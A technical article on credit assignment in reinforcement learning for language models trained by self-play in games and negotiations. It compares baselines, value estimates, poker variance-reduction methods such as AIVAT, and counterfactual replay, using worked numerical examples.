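Cheng and colleagues note that their reward design encourages players to win in fewer turns. The winner's credits add up to 1, so each turn gets more credit in a shorter game. The opening gets 0.44 in a two-turn win and 0.12 in a five-turn win. Equal shares would also favour the shorter game, at 0.50 and 0.20, but the discount widens the gap. Games and messages both became shorter during training. This fits the incentive, although players might also win sooner because they get better at the game.

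A discount favours quick results even without this scaling. Suppose one plan wins half the time, while another wins 70 per cent of the time but takes three turns longer. With a discount factor of 0.8, the slower plan's first move earns on average 0.70 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.36 for every 0.50 that the quicker plan's first move earns, so training favours the plan that wins less often. In the negotiation formula, the effect reverses when a score is below average, because a longer dialogue then reduces the penalty on the early words. This rewards the model for dragging out a bad negotiation.

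### Later self-play systems

More recent systems have dropped the discount. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. It gives each turn the sum of all rewards from that turn onwards, with γ set to 1, and subtracts the average for players in the same role. In tic-tac-toe the result arrives only at the end, so every turn gets the same credit for it, apart from small adjustments for response format and length. Liu and colleagues also use whole-game returns in SPIRAL, and warn that these are very noisy in self-play because the opponent keeps changing.

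In Hanabi, the players earn a point for each card they play successfully, and each turn gets credit only for points earned on that turn or later. This can give later turns less credit than earlier ones. Suppose a player takes eight turns in every game, and the team scores on the second, fifth and eighth. The first turn then gets 3 points and the last gets 1. Subtracting the average over all eight turns, about 1.9, leaves the last turn with a score of about −0.9, even though it earned a point.

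*CAST* (2026) keeps winning as the objective but adds a separate score for each move. The score comes from a solver, a program that estimates how much closer to the goal, or further from it, each move left the player. An early move that settles the game can therefore get more credit than a routine one at the end. But each game needs its own solver, which is much harder to build for a negotiation in ordinary language than for a game with fixed moves.

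## What does subtracting a baseline correct, and what does it leave wrong?

A win is weaker evidence of good play if the player was likely to win anyway. Copying the result onto every turn ignores this, with or without a discount. The usual correction is to subtract an expected outcome, called a baseline, from the actual outcome. In the example game the player wins 54 per cent of the time, so with a baseline of 0.54 every turn of a won game scores +0.46 and every turn of a lost game scores −0.54.

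### Why the average update stays the same

For each turn, REINFORCE changes the model's parameters in proportion to *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*). The gradient ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely, and the outcome *R* sets the size of the step. With a baseline *b*, the step size becomes *R* − *b*. On average, the subtracted part has no effect:

E[*b* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)] = *b* Σ π(*a* | *s*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) = *b* Σ ∇π(*a* | *s*) = *b* ∇ Σ π(*a* | *s*) = *b* ∇1 = 0

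The sums run over all the actions in a position. The second step holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, and the last steps hold because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline can differ from one position to another, but it must not depend on the action, because we couldn't move it outside the sum if it did.

The baseline does change how much the updates vary from game to game. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of S, controls the first move of the example game. The gradient is then +0.5 after S and −0.5 after R, and we can calculate the update for any baseline:

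| Baseline | Score for a win | Score for a loss | Average update towards S | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.133 |
| 0.54 | +0.46 | −0.54 | 0.04 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.113 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.04 | 0.593 |

A baseline of 0.54 cuts the variance by 55 per cent, so the player needs fewer than half as many games to estimate the update equally well. With a baseline of 1, the player learns only from its losses. A baseline above 1.08 makes the variance higher than it would be with no baseline.

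### One running average for each role

SPIRAL, the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, keeps a separate baseline for each game and each role, such as the first player in tic-tac-toe. Moving first can be an advantage, and the two roles in Kuhn poker have different information, so the same result can be expected in one role and surprising in the other. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set every baseline to 0 before training.
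2. Play a game to its end, which gives each player a result *R* of +1, 0 or −1.
3. Update the baseline for each player's role: *b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*.
4. Subtract the baseline from the result to get the player's advantage, *R* − *b*.
5. Apply this one number to all of that player's turns.

Suppose the first player wins 60 per cent of the games and loses the rest. Its average result is +0.2, and the second player's is −0.2. Once the baselines have settled at these averages, a win earns the first player 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the second player 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A loss costs them 1.2 and 0.8 respectively. (Because step 3 comes before step 4, each baseline already contains a twentieth of the result. This makes every advantage 5 per cent smaller, so the wins actually earn 0.76 and 1.14, but it doesn't change the direction of the average update.)

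Subtracting a single baseline for both players changes nothing in a zero-sum game. Each player's gain is the other's loss, so the average result over both roles is always zero.

### Training without the baseline

Liu and colleagues tested the role baselines by comparing their method with plain REINFORCE, which uses the raw result. Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each. Without the baselines, the model stopped reasoning about its moves before making them. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and some contained only the chosen move, such as a bet. With the baselines, responses stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters.

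Accuracy on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent without the baselines. Accuracy on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 per cent without them and rose from 40 to 47 per cent with them. Without the baselines, the size of the updates also fluctuated sharply and then dropped almost to zero. The paper is inconsistent about when the collapse happened, placing it within 100 steps, around step 150 or after 200 steps.

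Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high variance of the updates, but role baselines may reduce that variance only slightly. In the example with averages of +0.2 and −0.2, they lower the average squared score from 1.00 to 0.96. A running average adds noise because half its weight falls on the latest 14 games, and this noise cancels more than half of the reduction. The reduction is larger if one role wins much more often. With averages of +0.6 and −0.6, the average squared score falls by 36 per cent before the added noise.

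Another possible cause is that SPIRAL makes two passes over each batch of games. The proof that a constant has no average effect assumes the current policy produced the games. By the second pass the policy has changed, so a constant push on everything the first player wrote no longer cancels exactly. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The benchmark gains come from the whole system. Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised it to 39.7. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, self-play raised the average only from 23.9 to 25.9. When Feng and colleagues ran the SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the original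 gain.

### A blunder that still scores +0.46

The role baseline corrects for the player's chance of winning before the game, but not for the quality of each move. In the example game, the player blunders at turn 2 in 500 of 1,000 games and wins 170 of those 500. The blunders score +0.46 in the 170 wins and −0.54 in the 330 losses. The average of −0.20 is exactly the true advantage of a blunder, but 34 per cent of the blunders still get a positive score.

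Subtracting any baseline between 0 and 1 gives wins positive scores and losses negative scores. If we used only the sign of each score, we would get the whole-game labels back, with the same 36 per cent of them wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, subtracts the average result of a group of attempts and divides by their standard deviation. *CAST* criticises GRPO because it also gives every turn of a game the same credit when only the ending earns a reward.

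The average of −0.20 also combines two very different positions:

| Position | Move | Average score with baseline 0.54 | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| Good | B | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Poor | A | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Poor | B | −0.44 | −0.20 |

A blunder in the good position and an accurate move in the poor one get the same average score, just as they have the same action value. The average update still favours A in both positions, since A scores 0.40 more than B in each. But this difference shows only if the player tries both moves in the same position many times, which is rarely possible in a long conversation.

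If the baseline were the value of each position, 0.70 or 0.30, the average scores would equal the true advantages, but scores from single games would still mislead. A blunder followed by a win would score +0.30 in the good position and +0.70 in the poor one. Even a perfect baseline can't give such a blunder a negative score, because the baseline depends only on the situation before the move, while the result depends on everything after it.

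### Rating the reasoning of a whole game

Feng and colleagues start from SPIRAL's advantage and adjust it with GPT-4's ratings of the player's reasoning:

Adv′ = Adv × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The coefficient φ ranges from 0 to 1. It is higher for reasoning that could transfer to other subjects, such as listing cases and calculating expected values, than for rules of thumb about kings and queens. The reward ψ ranges from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent over the game. Games that GPT-4 didn't rate get the average rating of their batch.

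All of a player's turns still get the same score. If the first player wins with an advantage of 0.8 and gets a φ of 0.5 and a ψ of 1, every turn scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, including any blunders. If the player loses with the same ratings, every turn scores −0.4 instead of −1.2.

The coefficient φ also scales losses, so abstract reasoning in a lost game gets the full penalty, while a rule of thumb may get none. If abstract reasoning wins no more often than other reasoning, the larger rewards and penalties cancel, and φ gives no net reward for abstraction. The ψ term does reward the qualities it measures, whether or not the player wins.

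Their ablation removes only ψ, leaving SPIRAL with φ, so comparing it with their own SPIRAL run shows what φ adds. On the eight tests, the averages are 37.5 for SPIRAL, 40.8 with φ and 43.3 with both. Across these eight and a programming test, removing ψ lowered every score except the one on Minerva Math, a mathematics test, which rose by 1.1 points. The largest drops were 6.7 points on a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems and 7.5 points on a 2023 competition with 40, which amount to only two and three problems.

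Five human annotators, who didn't know which model wrote each piece of reasoning, also preferred the full method. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it 4.18 for how well the reasoning progressed, compared with 3.36 without ψ and 3.08 for SPIRAL. This is good evidence that the ratings change how the model reasons. But the annotators didn't judge whether each move was good, so their scores don't measure how accurately the method assigns credit to individual turns.

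### When every game ends the same way

Subtracting a baseline leaves a learning signal only if results vary. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, found that results often stop varying in games played through open conversation. They studied a trade in five goods, a negotiation over two dollars, and Don't Say It, in which each player tries to make the other say a secret word. With existing self-play methods, nearly all games soon ended in the same result. The role baseline then matched that result, so the advantages approached zero and learning stopped. In the trading game, the training reward and the length of games grew normally while the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell.

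Removing the baseline would not solve this, because when every result is the same, the average update is zero with or without it. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the average update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the results. Identical results contain no information about which moves are better.

Their method, DEPT, therefore changes the scores. It keeps a fast and a slow running average for each role. If the two averages are close and most games end the same way, it treats training as stuck. It then moves the baseline for the most common result towards the highest value the fast average has ever reached, and the baseline for every other result towards the lowest. As a result, training reinforces common results less and rare ones more.

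Suppose 90 per cent of games are draws and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses. If both averages are at 0 and the extremes are +1 and −1, the formula gives a draw −0.80, a win +1.80 and a loss −0.20, so a loss scores better than a draw. This may help the model stop drawing nearly every game. But the baseline depends on the result, and therefore on the player's actions, so the proof that it has no average effect doesn't apply, and the model trains for a different goal while the correction lasts.

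Wang and colleagues found that the correction improved play when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models. With DEPT, the model won 56.7 per cent of its games of Don't Say It, compared with 45.9 per cent with SPIRAL. In the trading game the figures were 32.4 and 16.8 per cent, even though that comparison used the best checkpoint of each rival method and only the final checkpoint of DEPT. DEPT still gives every turn of a game the same score, so these gains come from keeping the results varied and not from identifying the better moves.

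### A separate advantage for each turn

MARSHAL (Yuan and colleagues), called MARS in an earlier version, adds up the rewards from each turn onwards before it subtracts the role's average. The order matters. Suppose every game has four turns and earns one point on the last. The average reward per turn is 0.25. If we subtract this from each reward and then add up the rest of the game, the first turn scores 0 and the last 0.75, although every game went equally well. If we add up first, every turn scores 1, and subtracting the average, also 1, leaves them all at 0.

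In tic-tac-toe, only the bonuses for format and length make the reward differ from turn to turn within a game, and they don't depend on how good the moves were. A valid reply earns 0.05 and a short one up to 0.5 more, while winning the game earns 2. The bonuses are small for a single turn, but each turn is also credited with those of later turns, so the first of four turns can collect up to 2.2 in bonuses and the last only 0.55.

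Yuan and colleagues report that both the turn-level scores and the separate role averages are essential, but their results are mixed. They tested each model over 1,000 games against strong opponents or, in Hanabi, with itself:

| Model trained on tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe, moving first | Tic-tac-toe, moving second | Kuhn poker, moving second | Small Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.3 | 32.1 | 3.4 | 50.5 |
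| Without turn-level scores | 74.6 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 34.8 |
| Without separate role averages | 82.7 | 31.2 | 11.2 | 44.1 |

The turn-level scores helped the second player at tic-tac-toe, perhaps because a turn's score no longer included bonuses earned earlier in the game. They can't have helped by identifying good moves. Removing the role averages caused no collapse like the one in SPIRAL, and the first player did better without them. The two systems differ in other ways, including the starting model, but the result suggests that separate role baselines aren't always needed for stable training.

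Wang and colleagues compared MARSHAL with a version of GRPO that also separates the roles but gives all of a player's turns the same score. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average win rates were within two points of each other in all three conversation games, and MARSHAL led in only one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, MARSHAL led in all three, by 1.4 to 5.9 points.

To give turns different credit when only the ending earns a reward, a method needs a baseline that changes during the game. *RTPO* (2026), which trains agents on tasks rather than through self-play, returns to the same position several times, lets the model choose a new response each time and plays on to the end. It uses the average result as the baseline for that position. Events before the turn no longer affect the comparison, but chance and mistakes after it still do, and every extra playout takes computing time.

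A learned estimate of each position's value avoids the repeated playouts. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use such an estimate to train a model that plays every participant in a conversation. They rejected GRPO's comparison within a group because participants in the same conversation influence one another, so their results are not independent attempts at the same task. Their method, OMAR, assigns the final reward to the last turn and works backwards, using the estimated values to calculate an advantage for each turn. It then works backwards through the tokens of each turn in the same way to divide the turn's credit among them. Treating the whole conversation as one string of tokens would make the advantages noisier as the number of turns grew.

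Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on social situations, such as a buyer and a seller arguing over the price of a car. In 100 conversations with the untrained model, their trained model scored higher than another model trained on rewards for single utterances. But the two trained models differed in more than their method of assigning credit, and GPT-5 models supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurately the learned values credited each turn.

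## How can a value estimate separate skill from luck?

A baseline still compares every turn with the final result. If a model can estimate the chance of winning from any position, we can instead score each move or message by how much it changes that chance. A message that lowers the chance from 0.70 to 0.50 scores −0.20, whoever wins.

### Learning to predict the result

In a real game, a model has to learn these predictions from play. The simplest method waits for the result *R* and moves the prediction for each position towards it:

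V(*s*ₜ) ← V(*s*ₜ) + α (*R* − V(*s*ₜ))

The step size α is a small number such as 0.1. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) analysed in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, moves each prediction towards the next one instead:

V(*s*ₜ) ← V(*s*ₜ) + α (V(*s*ₜ₊₁) − V(*s*ₜ))

At the last turn, the result replaces the next prediction. If the predictions come from a neural network, training changes its parameters by α × error × ∇V(*s*ₜ), where the error is the difference in brackets. The update also shifts the predictions for similar positions.

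In Sutton's example, a forecaster estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, temporal-difference learning raises the forecast for days like Monday straight away. A method that learns only from the final outcome waits until Saturday, and lowers the forecast for such days if Saturday happens to be dry.

Suppose every prediction in the example game starts at 0.50, α is 0.1, and the first game goes S, good position, B, win. Learning from the result raises the predictions for both the start and the good position to 0.55. Temporal-difference learning raises only the prediction for the good position, because the prediction that followed the start was also 0.50. The prediction for the start begins to rise the next time a game passes through the good position.

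Temporal-difference learning is slower here, but its targets vary much less once the later predictions are accurate. From the start, the result is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.248, while the next prediction is 0.70 or 0.30, with a variance of 0.038. The disadvantage is that these predictions can be biased, whereas results average out to the true value. If the model wrongly values the good position at 0.90, the targets for the start average 0.66 instead of 0.54, and they stay too high until the model corrects that estimate.

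Temporal-difference learning can also use evidence from other games. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, illustrate this with two starting positions that lead to the same third position. If a learner averages the results from each start separately, games from one start don't help it value the other. Temporal-difference learning updates the value of each start using the estimate for the shared position, which games from both starts improve.

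Sutton's TD(λ) is a compromise between the two rules. Each change in prediction also adjusts the earlier predictions, with a weight of λᵏ for the prediction *k* turns back. With λ at 0, only the latest prediction changes, as in the second rule. With λ at 1, if the model applies the adjustments only after the game ends, they add up to *R* − V(*s*ₜ) for each prediction, the error in the first rule, because the gap between a prediction and the result is the sum of all the changes in between.

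### Dividing the result between the players and chance

The same sum can separate skill from luck. For a game with positions *s*₀ to *s*ₙ,

*R* − V(*s*₀) = [V(*s*₁) − V(*s*₀)] + [V(*s*₂) − V(*s*₁)] + … + [*R* − V(*s*ₙ)]

Every value after V(*s*₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Now count each player's turn and each chance event, such as the deal of a card, as a separate step. A move by the player leads to a position worth Q(*s*, *a*), so the change in value is the advantage of that move. A move by the opponent changes the value by the opponent's advantage, measured in the first player's chance of winning, so a good move by the opponent counts as negative. A chance event changes the value by the difference between what happened and the average of what could have happened. Grouping the steps gives

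*R* − V(*s*₀) = Σ player's advantages + Σ opponent's advantages + Σ effects of chance

Pan and Schölkopf derive a version with two groups, called skill and luck. They treat the environment as an imaginary agent called nature, whose actions are the random events. For a single learner, nature would include the opponent. The example game also combines the opponent's replies with chance, so "luck" below covers both.

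Here is the decomposition for a game that the player won despite a blunder:

| Event | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after | Change | Due to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player chooses S | 0.54 | 0.62 | +0.08 | Play |
| The good position follows | 0.62 | 0.70 | +0.08 | Luck |
| The player chooses B | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | Play |
| The player wins | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 | Luck |
| Total | | | +0.46 | |

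The total is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, the score that a constant baseline would give to both turns. Now S gets +0.08 and the blunder gets −0.20. Together the player's moves contributed −0.12, and luck contributed +0.58. If the player had instead chosen A in the good position and lost, the moves would have scored +0.08 and +0.20, and luck −0.82.

To get these scores, the model has to estimate the player's probability of winning just after the move, before any random event or reply from the opponent. If it only values positions in which the player is about to move, the luck that follows a move becomes part of that move's score. R followed by the good position then scores 0.70 − 0.54 = +0.16, and S followed by the poor position scores −0.24. The sign is wrong for 30 per cent of first moves, compared with 42 per cent for whole-game labels. Second moves show no improvement over whole-game labels, because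 the next value is the result of the game. In Go or a conversation, the model can easily avoid this problem by valuing the board with the player's stone on it, or the transcript with the player's message in it, before anyone replies.

### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, shows how a value estimate can fail even with a large supply of games. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the winner from a board position (*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016). They used the first of the two rules above, which moves each prediction towards the final result.

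The network was first trained on complete games between people. Successive positions in a game differed by only one stone but shared the same training target, the game's result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions it had not seen.

To fix this, they generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game. The error was then 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. Some of the improvement on new positions could come from using self-play instead of human games, but the much smaller gap between the two errors shows that the network was memorising results less.

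Memorisation would be especially harmful for credit assignment. A model that had memorised every result would predict a win probability of 1 throughout each won game, so every move in that game would score 0, including the blunders. Value models for conversations face the same risk, because each position repeats almost all the text of the one before.

AlphaGo chose moves by combining playouts with its value network's estimates of the chance of winning after possible moves. A single evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as playouts with the policy network trained by reinforcement learning, but took 15,000 times less computation. That training still used whole-game labels, and the resulting policy network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version that only imitated human experts.

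### Subtracting luck from poker results

Poker researchers use the same decomposition to measure how good a player is, because chance can hide even large differences in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match of 80,000 hands between four professionals and a program called Claudico. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

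*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of a poker hand in which the better player loses. Alice has two jacks, and Bob has a six and a five. Two more sixes appear on the board, and Bob wins nine small bets. The paper concludes that Alice outplayed Bob, because she had a large advantage before the sixes came and saved one big bet in the last round by checking and calling when most players would have bet.

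Their method subtracts the estimated effect of every chance event from the result:

Adjusted result = *R* − Σ (value after the event − average value over the possible events)

The rules determine the probability of each card, so every correction averages zero, even if the values are wrong. Suppose we value the good position in the example game at 0.90 instead of 0.70. After S, the average over the two positions is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. We subtract 0.12 if the good position follows and add 0.48 if the poor one does. The correction still averages zero, because 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.2 × 0.48. Bad estimates make the method less useful, but they don't bias the result towards either player. In a test of 70,000 hands between two copies of a program, the adjustment reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand.

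AIVAT extends this to the choices of any player whose strategy the researchers know. It also averages over the private cards that this player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of a program, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 to 8.10 chips. This cut the variance by 90 per cent, so researchers need about a tenth as many hands. Correcting only for the cards cut it by a third. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, reports a larger reduction with a newer implementation, which made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 unadjusted ones.

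But AIVAT also subtracts what credit assignment needs to measure. It aims to estimate the average strength of a whole strategy, so it treats a known player's random choice, such as whether to bluff or fold, as noise. Applying it to both the moves and the luck in the won game above gives 1 − 0.58 + 0.12 = 0.54. Every other game would also give 0.54, which is a perfect estimate of the player's strength but doesn't show which move was the mistake. To grade moves, we have to keep the player's advantages and remove only the rest.

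Even for measuring players, the value estimates must not come from the hands under examination. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against professionals and fitted the values to minimise the variance of the adjusted results on those same hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players consider even a twentieth of that rate immense, and the players cannot all win, because one player's gain is another's loss. By changing the fitting target, Kim and Sandholm could make the same player look like a significant winner or a significant loser. They conclude that researchers should fix the values before seeing the data.

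### When the values are wrong

A wrong value does more harm in a turn-level label than in AIVAT, because a label for a single turn has no known probabilities that make its errors cancel. The total can't be used to find these errors either, because it depends only on the starting value and the result. In the won game it is 0.46 whatever we assume about the positions in between.

Some error arises because the model has to generalise from similar positions. If it can't distinguish the good position from the poor one, it values both at 0.54, their average weighted by how often they occur. If it learns from its next prediction, S and R both appear to lead to a chance of 0.54, so both get an advantage of zero. More games would not fix this, but learning from results would, because S wins 62 per cent of the time and R only 46 per cent. Burch and colleagues' values for no-limit poker had a similar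 weakness, since they came from a simplified game that did not distinguish most card situations. AIVAT still worked well with these values, but they would have been a poor basis for judging a single bet.

The estimates can also be wrong when the players differ from those used to produce them. Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with values from a nearly perfect player facing itself. When that player faced itself in the test and one side's strategy was known, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8 per cent. When the opponent called or raised at random, the reduction was between 48 and 75 per cent, depending on whose strategies AIVAT used. So a value model trained on self-play may misjudge messages to people who respond differently from the players in its training games.

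Pan and Schölkopf offer a partial remedy, Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation, which can learn the advantages for one policy from games that another policy played. It fits the starting value, the advantages and the effects of luck together so that they add up to the observed results, rather than learning values and subtracting them. The fit also requires the advantages in each position to average zero under the policy of interest, and the effects of luck after each action to average zero. The second requirement is hard to impose because the probabilities of the next positions are usually unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf train another model to estimate them. In a conversation, that model would have to predict how the other participants might reply.

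Hidden information causes a different kind of mistake. Bob would have folded at the start if he had seen Alice's jacks, but his call was reasonable given what he knew. Suppose a player has to call or fold, and the opponent's hidden card is equally likely to be weak or strong. Folding gives the player a 0.50 chance of winning the match. Calling gives a 0.90 chance against a weak card and 0.30 against a strong one, or 0.60 on average, so the player should call. If the policy picks each option half the time, a value model with access to the hidden card scores the call +0.20 against a weak card and −0.10 against a strong one. The average of +0.05 is correct, but if we keep only the sign of each score, we label half the calls as mistakes even though calling is the right decision.

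*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by defining values on the history the player has observed. The decomposition into skill and luck still holds, and discovering a strong card counts as luck instead of bad play. Information the player has not observed can still make training easier, and the training method SWEET-RL deliberately gives it to its value model.

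### Grading moves in a solved game

In a solved game, we can check a judgement of a move exactly. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, did this with tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions. They found the best moves in every position with minimax, which works backwards from finished games and assumes that each side always picks its best option. They then trained language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose these moves, so the reward for each move did not depend on who won a game. After training, the models chose a best move in 27 to 76 per cent of positions, depending on the model and set-up. The original models, answering in the same format, did so in 0.4 to 8.0 per cent.

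Even with perfect labels, the raw accuracy was misleading. The best model chose correctly in 83.1 per cent of positions with one or two legal moves and 63.6 per cent of those with five or more, but a random legal move would have been correct in 76.0 and 39.2 per cent of them. The model therefore achieved about 30 per cent of the possible improvement over chance in the positions with few moves and 40 per cent in those with many. Advantages include a similar correction, since a position's only legal move always has an advantage of zero.

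A solved game also lets researchers test whether a model generalises. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the best strategy, but the models chose corresponding moves only about 57 per cent of the time. The best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when Nagar and Tan drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. Value models built on similar language models could make the same kinds of error, although this study tested only the choice of moves.

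Minimax grades each move by its value under perfect play, which can differ from its value under the current policy. In the example game, a perfect player chooses S and then A, and wins 82 per cent of the time:

| Position | Move | Advantage under the current policy | Change compared with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S | +0.08 | 0 |
| Start | R | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Good or poor | A | +0.20 | 0 |
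| Good or poor | B | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The better moves are the same in both columns here, but they can differ. Suppose a sharp move wins every time if the player finds the right follow-up and loses otherwise, while a quiet move wins 60 per cent of the time. The sharp move is better under perfect play, but a player who finds the follow-up only 30 per cent of the time should choose the quiet move until that figure rises above 60 per cent. Values under the current policy identify the right move at each stage, but the model has to keep updating them. Using values under perfect play avoids this updating, but it can lead the player to choose moves they can't yet follow up.

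Grading moves by their result under perfect play also hides differences that matter in real games. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so minimax gives all nine the same grade. Against an opponent who makes mistakes, some win more often than others.

We can't calculate perfect play in larger games such as Go, which has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves. Silver and colleagues therefore approximated the value under perfect play with the value under their strongest policy. In AlphaGo, this worked better than using values from the weaker policy that imitated human experts.

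## What does replaying a game with one move changed measure, and what does it cost?

A value model predicts what would follow a move, and a finished game rarely shows whether the prediction was right. Counterfactual replay tests the move by playing on from it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Save the position, including any hidden cards or roles and the players' private notes.
2. Choose two or more candidate actions, such as the one the player took and another that the policy might have taken.
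3. Play each candidate out to the end of the game *n* times, with a fixed policy for every player.
4. Compare the average outcomes.

The average for an action estimates its action value, so the difference between two averages estimates Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*′). This is also the difference between the two actions' advantages, because the value of the position cancels out. The only error is sampling error, which shrinks as *n* grows.

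In the forty-turn game described earlier, the player who gave away a piece at turn 11 still won. If we replay the game repeatedly from turn 11, with and without the mistake, and the opponent usually finds the reply it missed the first time, the average outcomes will show that the move was bad. These averages show what tends to happen after each move, not what would have happened in that particular game.

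A move's average result depends on who plays the rest of the game. In the example game, S beats R by 0.16 if the player tosses a coin at turn 2. If the player instead gets careless when ahead and concentrates when behind, choosing B in the good position and A in the poor one, both positions are worth 0.50, and S and R are equally good. If the player does the opposite, the positions are worth 0.90 and 0.10, and S beats R by 0.32. So a replay has to use the policy we want to improve.

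Some games can't be replayed exactly. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that many simple simulators let researchers replay events exactly by restoring any state and controlling the randomness, but that the video game StarCraft does not. A text game between language models is easier to restore, because the program can save the transcript and the hidden information.

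### The cost of comparing S with R

A single playout has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236 after S and 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248 after R. With *n* playouts per move, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.236 + 0.248) / *n*)

With eight playouts per move, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about 0.25, larger than the true gap of 0.16. In 18 per cent of such comparisons R wins more playouts than S, and in 16 per cent they tie. It takes about 76 playouts per move for the gap to equal two standard errors, which is consistent with the total of about 150 games given earlier.

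With one playout per move, the comparison is no better than a pair of whole-game labels. R is the winning move in 34 per cent of the pairs in which one move wins and the other loses, the same share as when we paired first moves from won and lost games. That earlier pairing was possible only because every game began from the same position, whereas replaying creates a matched pair in a position that would otherwise occur once.

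The number of playouts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. For A against B, where the gap is 0.40, nine playouts per move are enough, but the earlier gap of 0.02 between two messages needs about 5,000 per message. Long games need more computation because every playout from an early turn has to run through all the later ones. Grading the first player's 20 turns in a 40-turn game, with two candidates per turn and 76 playouts per candidate, requires the model to write 60,800 further turns, as many as in 1,520 complete games.

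Systems trained on games often use methods that take less computation than replaying. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes an arena in which language models play social and strategic games. One team, In2AI, scaled its rewards for individual steps by the game's result, so that actions in won games got full credit and the same actions in lost games got less. No two steps had the same prompt, so the team compared each step with others from the same type of game. This adds almost no computation, but it compares moves made in different positions.

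### Getting more information from each playout

Comparing two moves takes fewer playouts if both use the same random numbers. In the example game, we draw a number between 0 and 1 to decide which position follows. S leads to the good position if the number is below 0.8, and R if it is below 0.4, so the two moves lead to different positions only when the number is between 0.4 and 0.8. We then use the same coin toss for the second move and the same random number for the result. S wins and R loses in 16 per cent of these paired playouts, and R never wins when S loses. Much of the luck cancels, so 21 playouts per move are enough.

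We can also replace the win or loss with a graded outcome. If we stop each playout after the second move and score it with the known chance of winning (0.9, 0.5 or 0.1), we remove the luck of the final result.

| How we compare S and R | Variance of one difference | Playouts needed per move |
|---|---|---|
| Separate playouts, win or loss | 0.484 | 76 |
| Same random number for the position only | 0.458 | 72 |
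| Separate playouts, graded outcome | 0.144 | 23 |
| Same random numbers throughout, win or loss | 0.134 | 21 |
| Same random numbers throughout, graded outcome | 0.038 | 6 |

(With so few playouts, the rule of two standard errors is only a rough guide.)

The second row shows why shared random numbers may help less in conversation. Once two messages differ, the replies to them differ, and the same random numbers produce unrelated words. The replays can still share the deal of the cards or the opponent's role, but if later events diverge, most of the benefit disappears. The grades in this example are also exact. If a judge or a learned value model supplies them instead, its errors can favour the wrong move however many playouts we run.

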